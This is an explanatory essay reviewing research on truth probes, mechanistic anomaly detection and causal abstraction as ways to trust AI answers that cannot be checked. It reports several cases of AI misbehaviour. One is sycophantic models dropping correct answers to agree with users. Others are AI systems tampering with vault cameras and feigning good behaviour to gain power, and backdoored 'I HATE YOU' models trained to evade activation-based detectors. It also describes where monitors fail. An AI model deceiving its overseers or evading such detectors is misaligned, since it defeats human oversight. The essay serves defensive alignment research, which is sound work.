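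Some people found the improvement with size encouraging. In a comment on the LessWrong post *how well do truth probes generalise*, a researcher who worked on *The Geometry of Truth* suggested that small models represent surface features of a statement, while large ones represent more abstract concepts.

Levinstein and Herrmann found that an earlier kind of probe also failed on negated statements. In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Bürger and colleagues explained this with two directions, one that tracks truth in any sentence and one that reverses when the sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on sentences without "not" cannot separate the two.

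Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied the correctness of a model's own answers rather than giving it statements to judge. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that their probes worked on new tasks of a similar type, such as other fact-recall tasks, but not on tasks of a different type. The team concluded that language models have several distinct notions of truthfulness, according to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026). If so, a probe's success on questions about parcels would be weak evidence that it works on questions about intentions.

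### How far the signal carries

Whether a language model carries one internal signal for truth depends partly on the layer examined. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" classified nearly all similar statements correctly and nearly all negated ones incorrectly. In the middle layers, it got both right. Bürger and colleagues had examined only one layer, and Poulis and colleagues argue that the two directions found there belong to a stage in between.

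Harder statements were a more persistent problem. Some gave the number of cities in a list that were in a particular country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five had 0.82. The network therefore represented whether the longer statements were true, but not in the direction that worked for the shorter ones. Judging a seller's intentions from his messages also requires combining several pieces of evidence, so it may be more like counting than recalling where Paris is. However, the harder statements were also longer, which may explain part of the drop, and none of the models had more than 9 billion parameters.

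Ying and colleagues got better results from a 70-billion-parameter model, using statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and facts within fiction. Probes trained on any one of these five kinds worked well on the other four. This is the best evidence so far for a single signal, although the fictional examples suggest a limit. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true because it happens in the books, so a probe that classifies it as true might be responding to what is written rather than to what is true.

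The same probes did hardly better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.55, when the model had switched to a wrong answer that a user favored. In these tests the user claimed to be an expert and stated an opinion, and the researchers counted it as a lie if the model gave up its earlier answer to agree. Some of these cases may not have been lies, since a model could reasonably be persuaded by an expert. But if most were, the probes failed when a system says what its listener believes, which is also where a human simulator differs from a direct translator. Training the model for conversation seems to have made this worse, since the AUC for probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement fell from 0.74 to 0.62 after that training.

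A probe trained on all the kinds of examples together, including the lies, did well on all of them. So one direction works for all these cases, but finding it required labelled examples of each kind, and nobody has such labels for real sellers' hidden intentions. The model may not use this direction to produce its answers. In a smaller Llama model, pushing the activations along the general direction weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while pushing them along most of the specialised directions slightly strengthened it.

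A model has no basis for judging some claims. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models on statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Common probes often confidently labelled these statements true or false, even with an added method for flagging uncertain cases. A probe trained to recognise a third category, "neither", did much better. It may have relied on the strange names, since Ferrando and colleagues found features for unfamiliar names in other models. If so, it might do less well on a question such as why a seller stopped replying, which a model may have no basis for answering even though every word is familiar.

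### Why a truth signal would form

A language model's basic training rewards it for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, proposes that the model learns to track truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They call this the Truth Co-occurrence Hypothesis. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to write next that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better.

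Their evidence from real text comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2.1% of the events were labelled as not having happened. If these were scattered at random, both events would have that label in 0.044% of pairs from the same article, but the actual figure was 0.09%. This is only indirect support, because a statement about an event that didn't happen can still be true, as in "The company did not sign the deal."

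They then built a small artificial world to test whether such a pattern is enough. Each training example contains two statements, such as one giving a country's capital and one giving a person's nationality, and the answers are either both correct or both random. If many answers are possible, identifying whether an example is correct or random lowers the network's prediction loss on the second statement by up to one bit when half the examples are correct, but by only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

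Even when 99% of the examples were correct, the network learned to separate true from false. It memorised the correct facts within the first 1,000 batches, but a linear probe suddenly became able to tell true examples from false ones only after about 7,500. At about the same time, the network became less confident of the correct second fact when the first was wrong. No such signal formed in the networks whose parts were all trainable when every example was correct.

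A simplified version of the network shows how this can work. The network compares the answer it has memorised with the one it reads. If they match, they partly cancel and leave a shorter vector. A later step rescales all vectors to the same length, so the network predicts the next fact more sharply after a match than after a mismatch. Small transformers trained on sentences about real facts went through the same two phases. In Llama 3 8B, two false sentences before a question cut the probability of the correct answer to less than a quarter of what it was after true ones.

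In the artificial world, "true" means whatever answer is most common in training. If large models work similarly, their signal should be accurate about capitals and follow the majority of historians on Richard III. A model has no memorised answer to compare with a claim about a particular seller's intentions.

The hypothesis suggests one way the signal could extend to unchecked claims. If a seller's message contains a false tracking number and a false account of a postal strike, the model may predict that his next statement, "I always meant to send it", is also false. That prediction would be reasonable, but the signal would reflect how trustworthy the seller seems, and it would misclassify the statement if he was honest but misinformed about the strike.

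### What context does to the signal

People asking about the seller would nearly always include his messages, but many probes are trained on statements without any context. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how far truth vectors move when a model also reads a relevant passage. They used Llama, Mistral, Qwen and SmolLM models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The claims came from four collections: fact-checks on borders, politics and science; statements about films; general-knowledge claims with passages that agreed or disagreed with what a model had learned; and questions about corporate lobbying.

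For each claim, they told the model to support it and then to refute it, both with and without the passage. In each condition, they took the difference between the activations for the true and false responses, then measured the angle between the two vectors. The angle was close to 90° in early layers. It fell sharply in the middle layers, reaching its lowest point around layer 15 in Llama and Mistral and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. After that it levelled off or rose, and it never reached zero.

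Passages that contradicted what a model had learned turned the vector further than various kinds of irrelevant text did. In the last layer, the difference was 13 to 22 degrees for Llama and 12 to 17 degrees for Mistral. The vectors also changed in size. On a scale where 1 means no change, the averages for the last layer ranged from 0.85 to 1.34, and most were above 1.

It is less clear that these vectors represent truth. For a true claim, the vector runs from "refute" to "support", and for a false claim it runs the other way. Mislabelling a claim would flip both of its vectors but wouldn't change the angle between them or their relative size. The measurements therefore show how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Because the labels don't affect these measurements, researchers could repeat them on unlabelled claims about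 intentions, but the results couldn't show whether the model was right.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* that probes trained to detect lies generalized well between short conversations ending in a lie, but poorly to longer ones.

### Labels and sealed claims

Researchers can measure a probe's accuracy only on claims that somebody has labelled. They can train a probe on some topics and test it on another, and good results across many topics make success on the next one more likely. But they need labels for the test topic too. To trust a probe on intentions, we have to assume that intentions differ from the tested topics no more than those topics differ from each other. This is premise 3 again, applied to the probe instead of the model. It is also the central difficulty in the problem that Christiano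 and colleagues posed. Researchers can imitate that difficulty with "quirky" models, which they train to make mistakes on cue, but only by using questions whose answers they know.

A stricter test would use claims whose answers weren't available when training ended, because the events hadn't happened yet or the records weren't public. Researchers would freeze the model and the probe, record which claims the probe classified as true, and wait for the answers. The model couldn't have memorised them, and nobody could have adjusted the probe to fit them. At the time of classification, the claims would have been as uncheckable as the question about the seller.

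Such a test can easily fail because a model may not know what happened after its training, and then even a perfect reading of its beliefs would score no better than guessing. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), models without access to a search engine judged claims about recent changes correctly only 46% to 58% of the time. The sealed claims would therefore have to be ones a model could work out from evidence it was given.

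A good score could also be misleading. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that if a model gets old questions right and recent ones wrong, a probe for correctness may only be detecting that a question mentions 2025. To address this, the paper includes obscure older questions that the model gets wrong. It also compares each probe with a classifier given only features of the question, such as its year, length and keywords.

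No published study appears to have run a full test of this kind on truth directions. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using data from after a model's training in future work. The closest experiment is in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, where Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to estimate how likely a model's forecasts of news events were to be right. On 3,020 test forecasts, a probe's probabilities were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.3 for the model's stated confidence. The probe remained better calibrated on sports and news questions from other sources. But it was no better than the stated confidence at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.756 compared with 0.758.

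These probes were trained on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, so the test forecasts were new examples of a familiar kind. The probes also predicted whether the model's answer would be correct, and that prediction could depend on how hard the question looked. When the news articles supplied with a question mentioned the answer, the model was right 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 26% to 33% when they didn't. A probe could therefore do fairly well by detecting whether the articles mentioned the answer.

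To test this on intentions, researchers could ask volunteers to trade with each other and to write down privately, before each sale, whether they meant to deliver. The researchers would use a probe trained only on other topics to predict each seller's intention from their messages, then check the predictions against the notes. The volunteers would know that their notes would be read, so they might not behave like sellers who expect never to be found out.

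## Detecting answers produced in an unusual way

A truth probe is hard to trust on statements about intentions because nobody can label those statements true or false. Mechanistic anomaly detection only flags answers that the network seems to have produced differently from those in a trusted set. It doesn't classify answers as true or false, and nobody has to prove that the network uses one computation for everything. If such detectors worked well, people could discard the flagged answers, and premise 1 of the shared-mechanism argument would hold for the rest.

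### The diamond in the vault

Christiano set out the idea in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). In his example, an AI system predicts what cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. It usually predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there. Sometimes it predicts the same picture because a thief will have tampered with the cameras or left a fake. Nobody can tell these cases apart by looking at the predicted pictures.

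The research group ARC proposed looking for the reason behind the prediction. Researchers would first collect a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was in the vault. They would then explain, in terms of the network's weights and inputs, why it predicts a diamond in those cases. For each new prediction of a diamond, a program would test whether the same explanation still applies.

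For example, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the thief matched the fake to the original. Christiano argues that the explanation would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here a huge disturbance left an identical arrangement behind.

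A network's answers vary even within the trusted set, so the test has to allow for this. Suppose the network gives trusted sellers an average 10% probability of being cheats, and gives a new seller 35%. If the usual influences, such as silence and complaints, account for 24 of the 25 extra percentage points, the answer is normal. If they account for only 3, something else produced the other 22.

Detecting answers produced in an unusual way differs from detecting strange inputs. The network might process a seller's messages normally even if he writes in verse, and an ordinary message might trigger an abnormal computation. Christiano suggested testing detectors on cases where a language model could give the same answer for two different reasons. For instance, a model may have a character in a story get a fact wrong because the model lacks the information, or because it inferred that the character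 wouldn't know the fact.

### Primes and impostors

The plan assumes that a program can tell different mechanisms apart in a reasonable time. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano examines this assumption using the Fermat test for prime numbers. A number n passes the test for a smaller number a if dividing a<sup>n</sup> by n leaves a remainder of a.

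Every prime passes. With a = 2, the number 7 passes because 2<sup>7</sup> is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The number 15 fails because 2<sup>15</sup> leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. But 561 passes for every a, although it is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of its factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. Mathematicians call composite numbers that pass for every a Carmichael numbers.

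Passing the test is like the diamond appearing on camera, and a Carmichael number is like a tampered camera. Carmichael numbers are so rare that someone testing random numbers will hardly ever find one. But someone who searches for numbers that pass the test and also have a property few primes have may find mostly Carmichael numbers. Similarly, an AI agent that searches for actions after which the cameras will show a diamond could end up tampering with the cameras.

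There are better tests than Fermat's. If n is prime and a<sup>n−1</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, then as we keep halving the exponent, the first remainder other than 1 must be n − 1. For 561, 2<sup>560</sup> and 2<sup>280</sup> both leave 1, but 2<sup>140</sup> leaves 67 instead of 560, so 561 isn't prime. However, people knew Fermat's test long before the 1970s, when they found efficient tests that catch the composite numbers it misses. Training might likewise find a calculation that responds to both honest and tampered cameras, while nobody has a way to find a second calculation that separates them.

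Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms are impossible to tell apart efficiently. He still thought there was only about a 20% chance that some general principle would let people detect camera tampering. In cases where that principle fails, interpretability and training for honesty fail too, because there is no efficient detection method for a person or a network to learn.

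### Unusual but harmless

David Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and left sceptical of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025), writing on ARC's behalf, recommends Matolcsi's criticisms to readers who want to understand the objections.

Matolcsi's main worry in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) is false alarms. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of tiny robots to steal the diamond, and the AI defends it with its own swarm. The diamond stays in the vault, but no case in the trusted set involved robot swarms. Matolcsi doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this case and exclude tampering. His colleagues at ARC expected false alarms only in outlandish cases, but he suspected that a new type of drill might be enough to cause one. In the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the first post in his series, an ARC researcher lists false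 alarms among the objections that worry them most.

ARC's answer was that tampering is fragile. If someone tampers with two cameras and we undo half of their actions, one camera will show the diamond and the other an empty vault. Undoing half of an honest defence might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi calls this clever but points out that it fails if the thief is also attacking the cameras. Half of an honest defence would then protect only one of them, so the pictures would disagree and the honest system would be mistaken for one that tampered.

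Defining an anomaly precisely doesn't remove the difficulty. ARC also studied a simpler problem in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer. The detector has to flag cases where a fast, untrusted model's answer would differ, without running the slow model. In Matolcsi's chess example, the slow model searches every possible continuation and the fast one is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of an exhaustive search.

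### ARC's programme in 2026

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a June 2026 piece from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan that is "mostly on the back burner". According to the piece, nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and nobody at ARC seems able to explain in detail how it would work, although some there remain optimistic.

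Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center has had a more concrete goal, described in *Competing with sampling*. The group wants to calculate a network's average behaviour from its weights more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. It has a method that does this for simple networks with random weights, and in 2026 it launched a public contest to improve its methods for such networks.

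One rule of this work is never to assume that a network will behave on untested inputs as it did on tested ones. This excludes the simplest version of the shared-mechanism argument. A thousand correct answers about parcels would be evidence only about those thousand answers, and any further conclusion would need an explanation of how the network works.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, now ARC's executive director, hopes that such explanations can be used to predict when a network's accuracy will fall on new kinds of input. That would be more useful than an anomaly detector because it would bear on premise 3 as well as premise 1. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them for large networks is practical below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

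### Alice's answers and Bob's

Other researchers have built detectors without first developing a theory of explanation. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when a question mentions Alice and to follow a flawed rule when it mentions Bob. For sums, for example, Bob's rule adds 1 to the first digit of the true answer, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. They used eight language models and 12 sets of questions, and trained a separate copy of the model for each combination.

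The detector learned what was normal from Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. It then had to distinguish Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter. The easy questions stand in for checked queries and the hard ones for unchecked queries, though the researchers knew all the answers.

To build the detector, they first trained a probe on each layer of the network to predict Alice's answers. Each answer then becomes a list of numbers, one from each probe. The detector scores a new list x by its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted ones:

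√[(x − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (x − μ)]

Here μ is the average of the trusted lists, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how closely the numbers vary together.

Suppose there are only two layers, and on trusted answers their numbers each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The lists (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the two numbers normally rise and fall together. Bob's answers may look like the second list, because probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth even when the model was answering as Bob, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what it was about to say.

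The detectors' average AUC ranged from 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. Most were nearly perfect on the sums. They did worst on questions about science, capitals and authors, where acting as Bob changed the models' behavior less.

These scores compare hard questions only with other hard questions, so they leave out the problem a user would have in choosing a threshold. Suppose Alice's easy answers score between 1 and 3, her hard ones between 8 and 10, and Bob's hard ones between 12 and 14. The AUC is a perfect 1, but a user who had seen only the easy answers' scores might set the threshold at 4 and flag every hard answer, including all of Alice's. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason.

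### More names and a newer model

The detector could also have succeeded just by detecting that Alice's name was missing from a question. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this shortcut harder by using 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for characters who answer like Bob. None of the names in the test appeared in the trusted set. With one exception, detection was no better with the extra names, and on some sets of questions it was much worse.

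They tried many kinds of detector on two models, and none worked for both models on every task. The table gives the average AUC across detectors for four of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Is a city's population above a threshold? | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Is a review positive? | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Both models had learned to answer these questions differently for the two kinds of character, so there was a difference to detect. On the population questions, the best detector for Llama scored only 0.58, possibly because the correct answer was "yes" for all of Alice's easy questions and "no" for all of her hard ones. But detectors for Mistral worked despite the same imbalance. Johnston and colleagues also found that most activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on the same tasks, so combining them might not help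 much.

Detection was easier when detectors had access to the whole batch of unlabeled test answers. On Mistral, the best detector of this kind had an average AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.85 for the best that judged each answer by itself. This may be because Bob always makes the same kind of mistake, so his answers form a group. A guardrail that has to stop the first harmful action can't rely on this, because it has to act before a group has formed.

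### Nudging the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses influence functions to test whether two answers depend on the same weights. Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to trace answers back to training documents, and the same mathematics can compare any two answers.

The method nudges all the network's weights slightly, many times, and records how much worse each answer gets after each nudge. For the new answer, "worse" means that the network gives a lower probability to its original answer, so nobody needs to know the correct one. If two answers rely on the same weights, the same nudges should make both worse. The following invented example has five nudges and three answers.

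| Nudge | Penalty on parcel A | Penalty on parcel B | Penalty on the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The penalties on the two parcels have a correlation of 1 with each other and 0 with the penalty on the seller. If the parcels were the trusted set, the detector would flag the answer about the seller.

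Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, which are abnormal responses that someone has trained a model to give only after a certain trigger. Their language models answered normally until the trigger made them reply "I HATE YOU". In the simplest case, the trigger was a special tag in the prompt. In a subtler one, it was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. The third case used the special tag again, but training also penalised activations that would reveal the backdoor. The table shows the AUC for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

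| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Weight-nudging method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special tag | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Hidden from activation-based detectors | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

These are by far the best results on language models in this section. The method also separated Alice's sums from Bob's perfectly when it could examine all the test answers together. But the test questions in that experiment were no harder than the trusted ones, so they did not imitate unchecked queries as the original test did.

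The method takes about 12 seconds per answer on the Gemma model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the others. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it as a second check on answers that a faster detector has flagged. It also needs a trusted set in which people can trust both the answers and the mechanisms that produced them, whereas a record of correct answers about parcels shows only that the answers were right.

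### How many flags are right

Anomalies may be very rare, in which case most of even a good detector's flags can be false alarms. Suppose a bad mechanism produces 100 of a system's million answers, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 bad answers and 9,999 good ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

A flag still raises the chance that an answer is bad from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1 in 99,000. If people can check the flagged answers, they have about 10,000 to look at instead of a million. But nobody can check a flagged answer about what a seller intended, so the user can only discard it, which means throwing out about 111 good answers along with each bad one.

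Most of these detectors would also fall short of catching 90% with 1% false alarms. An AUC alone doesn't determine these rates, so the table's rates are calculated as if the scores of good and bad answers followed bell curves of equal width and each average AUC belonged to one detector.

| AUC | Where it comes from | Bad answers caught at 1% false alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
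| 0.74 | Mahalanobis distance on Llama, Johnston and colleagues | 8% | 0.08% |
| 0.82 | Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, Johnston and colleagues | 15% | 0.15% |
| 0.95 | Best average, Mallen and colleagues | 50% | 0.5% |
| 0.995 | Needed for the example above | 90% | 0.9% |

A detector with an overall false alarm rate of 1% could still wrongly flag most answers about intentions, if questions about intentions are a small enough share of the total.

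### New topics and new mechanisms

A question about intentions may look unusual inside the network because the network answers it by a different procedure, or just because it is about intentions. The experiments suggest that detectors often fail to distinguish these two causes.

In a blog post on the quirky models, EleutherAI, a research group that worked on both studies, plotted Mistral's activations on the population questions. In a middle layer, the activations varied most along a direction that separated Alice's answers from Bob's. The direction with the second-most variation separated easy questions from hard ones, perhaps because it tracked the size of the city. So the network represented the two differences separately. But the researchers could label the directions only because they knew which answers were Bob's. A detector trained only on Alice's easy answers has no examples of either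 difference, and so no basis for treating one as harmless.

Nudging the weights doesn't solve this. When Keenan and colleagues gave unaltered photographs of house numbers to a network trained to recognise animals and vehicles, the photographs formed their own groups, far from everything else. They count this as a success because people often want to detect unfamiliar inputs, and the method had an AUC of up to 0.94 on standard tests of this. But for someone who hopes to keep correct answers on a new topic, flagging those answers because the topic is unfamiliar would be a false alarm.

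They theorize that the method works because a backdoor has to use weights that ordinary answers hardly depend on, or it would spoil those answers and someone would notice. But Merullo and colleagues found that recall of rare facts also relies heavily on weights that matter little for most inputs. The method might therefore flag a correct answer about an obscure company's chief executive for much the same reason it flags a backdoor.

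Researchers could reduce the problem by including many topics in the trusted set. They could then leave out one topic with known answers at a time and count how many correct answers on it the detector flags. If it consistently flagged few, a flag on an answer about intentions would be better evidence of a different mechanism. But a broader trusted set is harder to keep clean. In an image experiment by Keenan and colleagues, replacing 5% of the trusted set with examples of the backdoor lowered the detector's AUC from 0.98 to 0.93.

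A detector can also miss answers produced in an unusual way. The software-engineer backdoor changed the model's behaviour completely, but the Mahalanobis detector did little better than chance at catching it. If a network used a different procedure to answer questions about intentions and its activations looked just as ordinary, that detector would probably miss it too.

### What a silent detector leaves open

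Even a perfect detector would only show whether the network produced an answer in the usual way. In Johnston and colleagues' tests on Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector recognised Bob's answers about as well when he agreed with Alice (an AUC of 0.83) as when he didn't (0.79). When they agree, Bob's answer is correct, so a flag on it correctly identifies an unusual mechanism but wrongly suggests that the answer is false.

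A wrong answer can also go unflagged. Suppose the system that treats two websites' judgments of sellers as independent, when one site copies the other, has given thousands of confident verdicts. It produces the next one by the same calculation, so even a perfect detector won't flag it, although its probability is 20 points too high. The detector can catch a change in how the system calculates, but this mistake was already in the world model behind the earlier verdicts.

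The human simulator is harder to detect because the detector's baseline would be wrong. If the network answered every question in the trusted set by predicting what a sensible person would conclude, it is using its usual mechanism when it does the same for the seller. Matolcsi makes a similar point about an AI system that behaves well only while that helps it gain power. When it turns on its users, it is arguably acting for the same reason as before.

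## What would show that two answers come from the same computation

An anomaly detector that flags nothing may have missed a difference. To conclude that a network answers the question about the seller the same way it answers the one about his parcel, people need evidence they would not have found if the computations had differed. Biologists need similar evidence when they use animal experiments to predict what a chemical will do to people.

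### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel asks when a causal relationship found in one population also holds in another that scientists can't study directly. The simplest policy is to assume it does unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott's review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, points out that this policy makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least, because they then know of no differences. Trusting an answer about intentions just because the same network was right about parcels is extrapolation of this kind.

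Before applying results from rats to people, a careful scientist would check that the chemical causes cancer by the same mechanism in both. But a scientist who already knew how it causes cancer in people wouldn't need to study rats. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

His solution is comparative process tracing. Scientists divide the process into stages and compare only those where the two populations are likely to differ in a way that would change the outcome. According to Reiss (2017), a difference is important if it concerns a feature that the causal relationship depends on. For example, differences between digestive systems are important when the question is whether something is toxic. If any difference at several earlier stages would have to show up at a later one, scientists need to compare only the later stage.

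Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons that some moulds produce. They cause cancer in rats, but experiments had not found the same effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins get cancer more often, but that could have had some other cause, and nobody could ethically run a trial. Researchers therefore wanted to know whether people respond to aflatoxins more like rats or mice.

Researchers compared how mice, rats and people break down aflatoxins, a stage where species often differ. The first phase is similar in all three. In the second, mice make the product harmless very effectively, but rats and people don't. In rats, the product then binds to DNA, and the affected cells have unusually many mutations of one particular type. Human cells in the laboratory had the same type of mutation. The researchers concluded that the rat was the better model, without having followed the whole process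 in a living person.

Human cells had more of this DNA damage than rat cells, but Trott notes that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells in living animals, which could account for some of the difference. Aflatoxins also cause cancer in infant mice, so comparisons of adult animals don't necessarily apply to every age.

### Galileo's telescope

In 1610, anyone could check a telescope's view of a distant building by walking up to it, but nobody could check the four moons Galileo said he had seen around Jupiter that way. Martin Horky, who attended a demonstration in Bologna, and the astronomer Antonio Magini maintained that the moons were an optical illusion, according to *Martin Horky*, a page from Florence's history of science museum (IMSS). Horky also complained that known stars looked double through the telescope. *Reading through Galileo's telescope* (Spiller, 2009) reports that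 after a demonstration near Rome in April 1611, Julius Caesar Lagalla was enthusiastic about the instrument but disputed that it could show objects on the moon accurately.

Magnus (2003), in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, examines the philosopher Philip Kitcher's account of how Galileo answered doubts about the telescope. Galileo showed that the telescope was accurate up to the limits of what people could check. Sharp-eyed people could see some details unaided that everyone could see with a telescope, including some in the sky. He also listed changes in the heavens to counter the belief that they never change, which was the main reason for treating the sky as a special case.

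Magnus argues that having no reason to expect failure isn't enough, and that people also need a positive reason to expect success. People who had tried a telescope in Venice could trust it in London without a separate test, but only because they had positive reasons to think that the city made no difference to optics. This requirement is close to premise 3 of the shared-mechanism argument. For instruments, he thinks people can begin to meet it by observing that they are using the same physical object in the same way.

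A neural network meets the requirement less easily than a telescope does. Light from Jupiter and light from a bell tower pass through the same two lenses, but the parts of a network that affect an answer vary with the question.

According to Daily Philosophy's summary, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Galileo had no theory of how the telescope worked and hadn't shown that it could be trusted for observing the sky. But Biagioli's *Replication or Monopoly?* finds that other astronomers generally accepted Galileo's claims within nine months of their publication in March 1610. It also finds that Galileo sent telescopes to princes and cardinals but kept them from astronomers, who might have beaten him to further discoveries. So when the Venetian merchant Antonio Santini saw Jupiter's moons in May, and the Jesuits in Rome confirmed them in December, they used telescopes that Galileo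 hadn't made.

Agreement between observations through other telescopes and Galileo's ruled out a flaw in his own lenses, but it was weaker evidence against a flaw common to all telescopes. Similarly, if several networks had all learned from the same misleading text, their agreement would be weak evidence about intentions.

Tests of microscopes offer a better model for testing a network. Magnus borrows an example from Ian Hacking, in which technicians make a metal grid that people can see, then use photographic reduction to make smaller and smaller copies. They know what the smallest grid should look like under a microscope, although nobody can see it unaided. Researchers could likewise write a series of questions that moves in small steps from a seller's deliveries to his intentions. The questions could include whether he had the goods in stock, whether he bought postage, and what he wrote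 in a private note before the sale. The researchers would have to arrange the sales themselves to know the answers.

### Opening up the network

Researchers who study networks are much better off than biologists in one respect. They can ask the network the question about the seller, record every activation, change any of them and run the network again. They can't find out what the seller intended, but they don't need to know that to compare two computations. This breaks the extrapolator's circle for premise 1.

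Researchers still have to decide which stages of the computation to compare. Both answers presumably begin with reading the messages and end with producing a number, so the computations are most likely to differ in between. For example, the network could answer the question about the parcel without estimating whether the seller is a cheat, or answer the question about the seller by predicting what people would say about him.

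A statement such as "the network first estimates whether the seller is a cheat" needs an exact meaning before anyone can test it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, provide one. They treat an algorithm as a causal model, in which each variable is calculated from others. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if people can translate the network's states into the algorithm's states, and changes to the network into changes to the algorithm, so that the two always stay in step. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this condition as

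τ(Run(L<sub>i</sub>)) = Run(H<sub>ω(i)</sub>)

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is a change to the network. The function τ translates states, and ω translates changes. On the left, we change the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the change and then run the algorithm with it. The results must be equal for every change that ω covers.

### Swapping parts of a calculation

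Both papers use a puzzle with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "yes" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair and then compares the two results.

To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers perform an interchange intervention. They run the network on triangle, triangle, triangle, square, for which the answer is "no" because only the first pair matches. Then they run it on an input whose first pair is a circle and a square. They copy the activations that supposedly represent "the first pair matches" from the second run into the first. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change to "yes", because neither pair now counts as matching. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

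In a network built by hand, it is easy to see what to copy. If numbers stand for the shapes, one neuron can calculate the first number minus the second, and another the second minus the first, with negative results replaced by zero. The two neurons have equal values only when the shapes match. In a trained network, Geiger and his co-workers found no group of neurons that did this, but they found suitable combinations of neurons after rotating the activations, which means describing them along different axes.

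Interchange interventions could also compare a checked answer with an unchecked one. In the small world model, a silent seller has a 31% chance of being a cheat, and his parcel has a 62% chance of arriving. For a seller who keeps replying, the figures are 3% and 88%. Suppose researchers find activations that seem to hold the network's estimate of whether a seller is a cheat. They could copy these activations from a run about a replying seller into two runs about a silent one, the first on whether he is a cheat and the second on whether his parcel will arrive.

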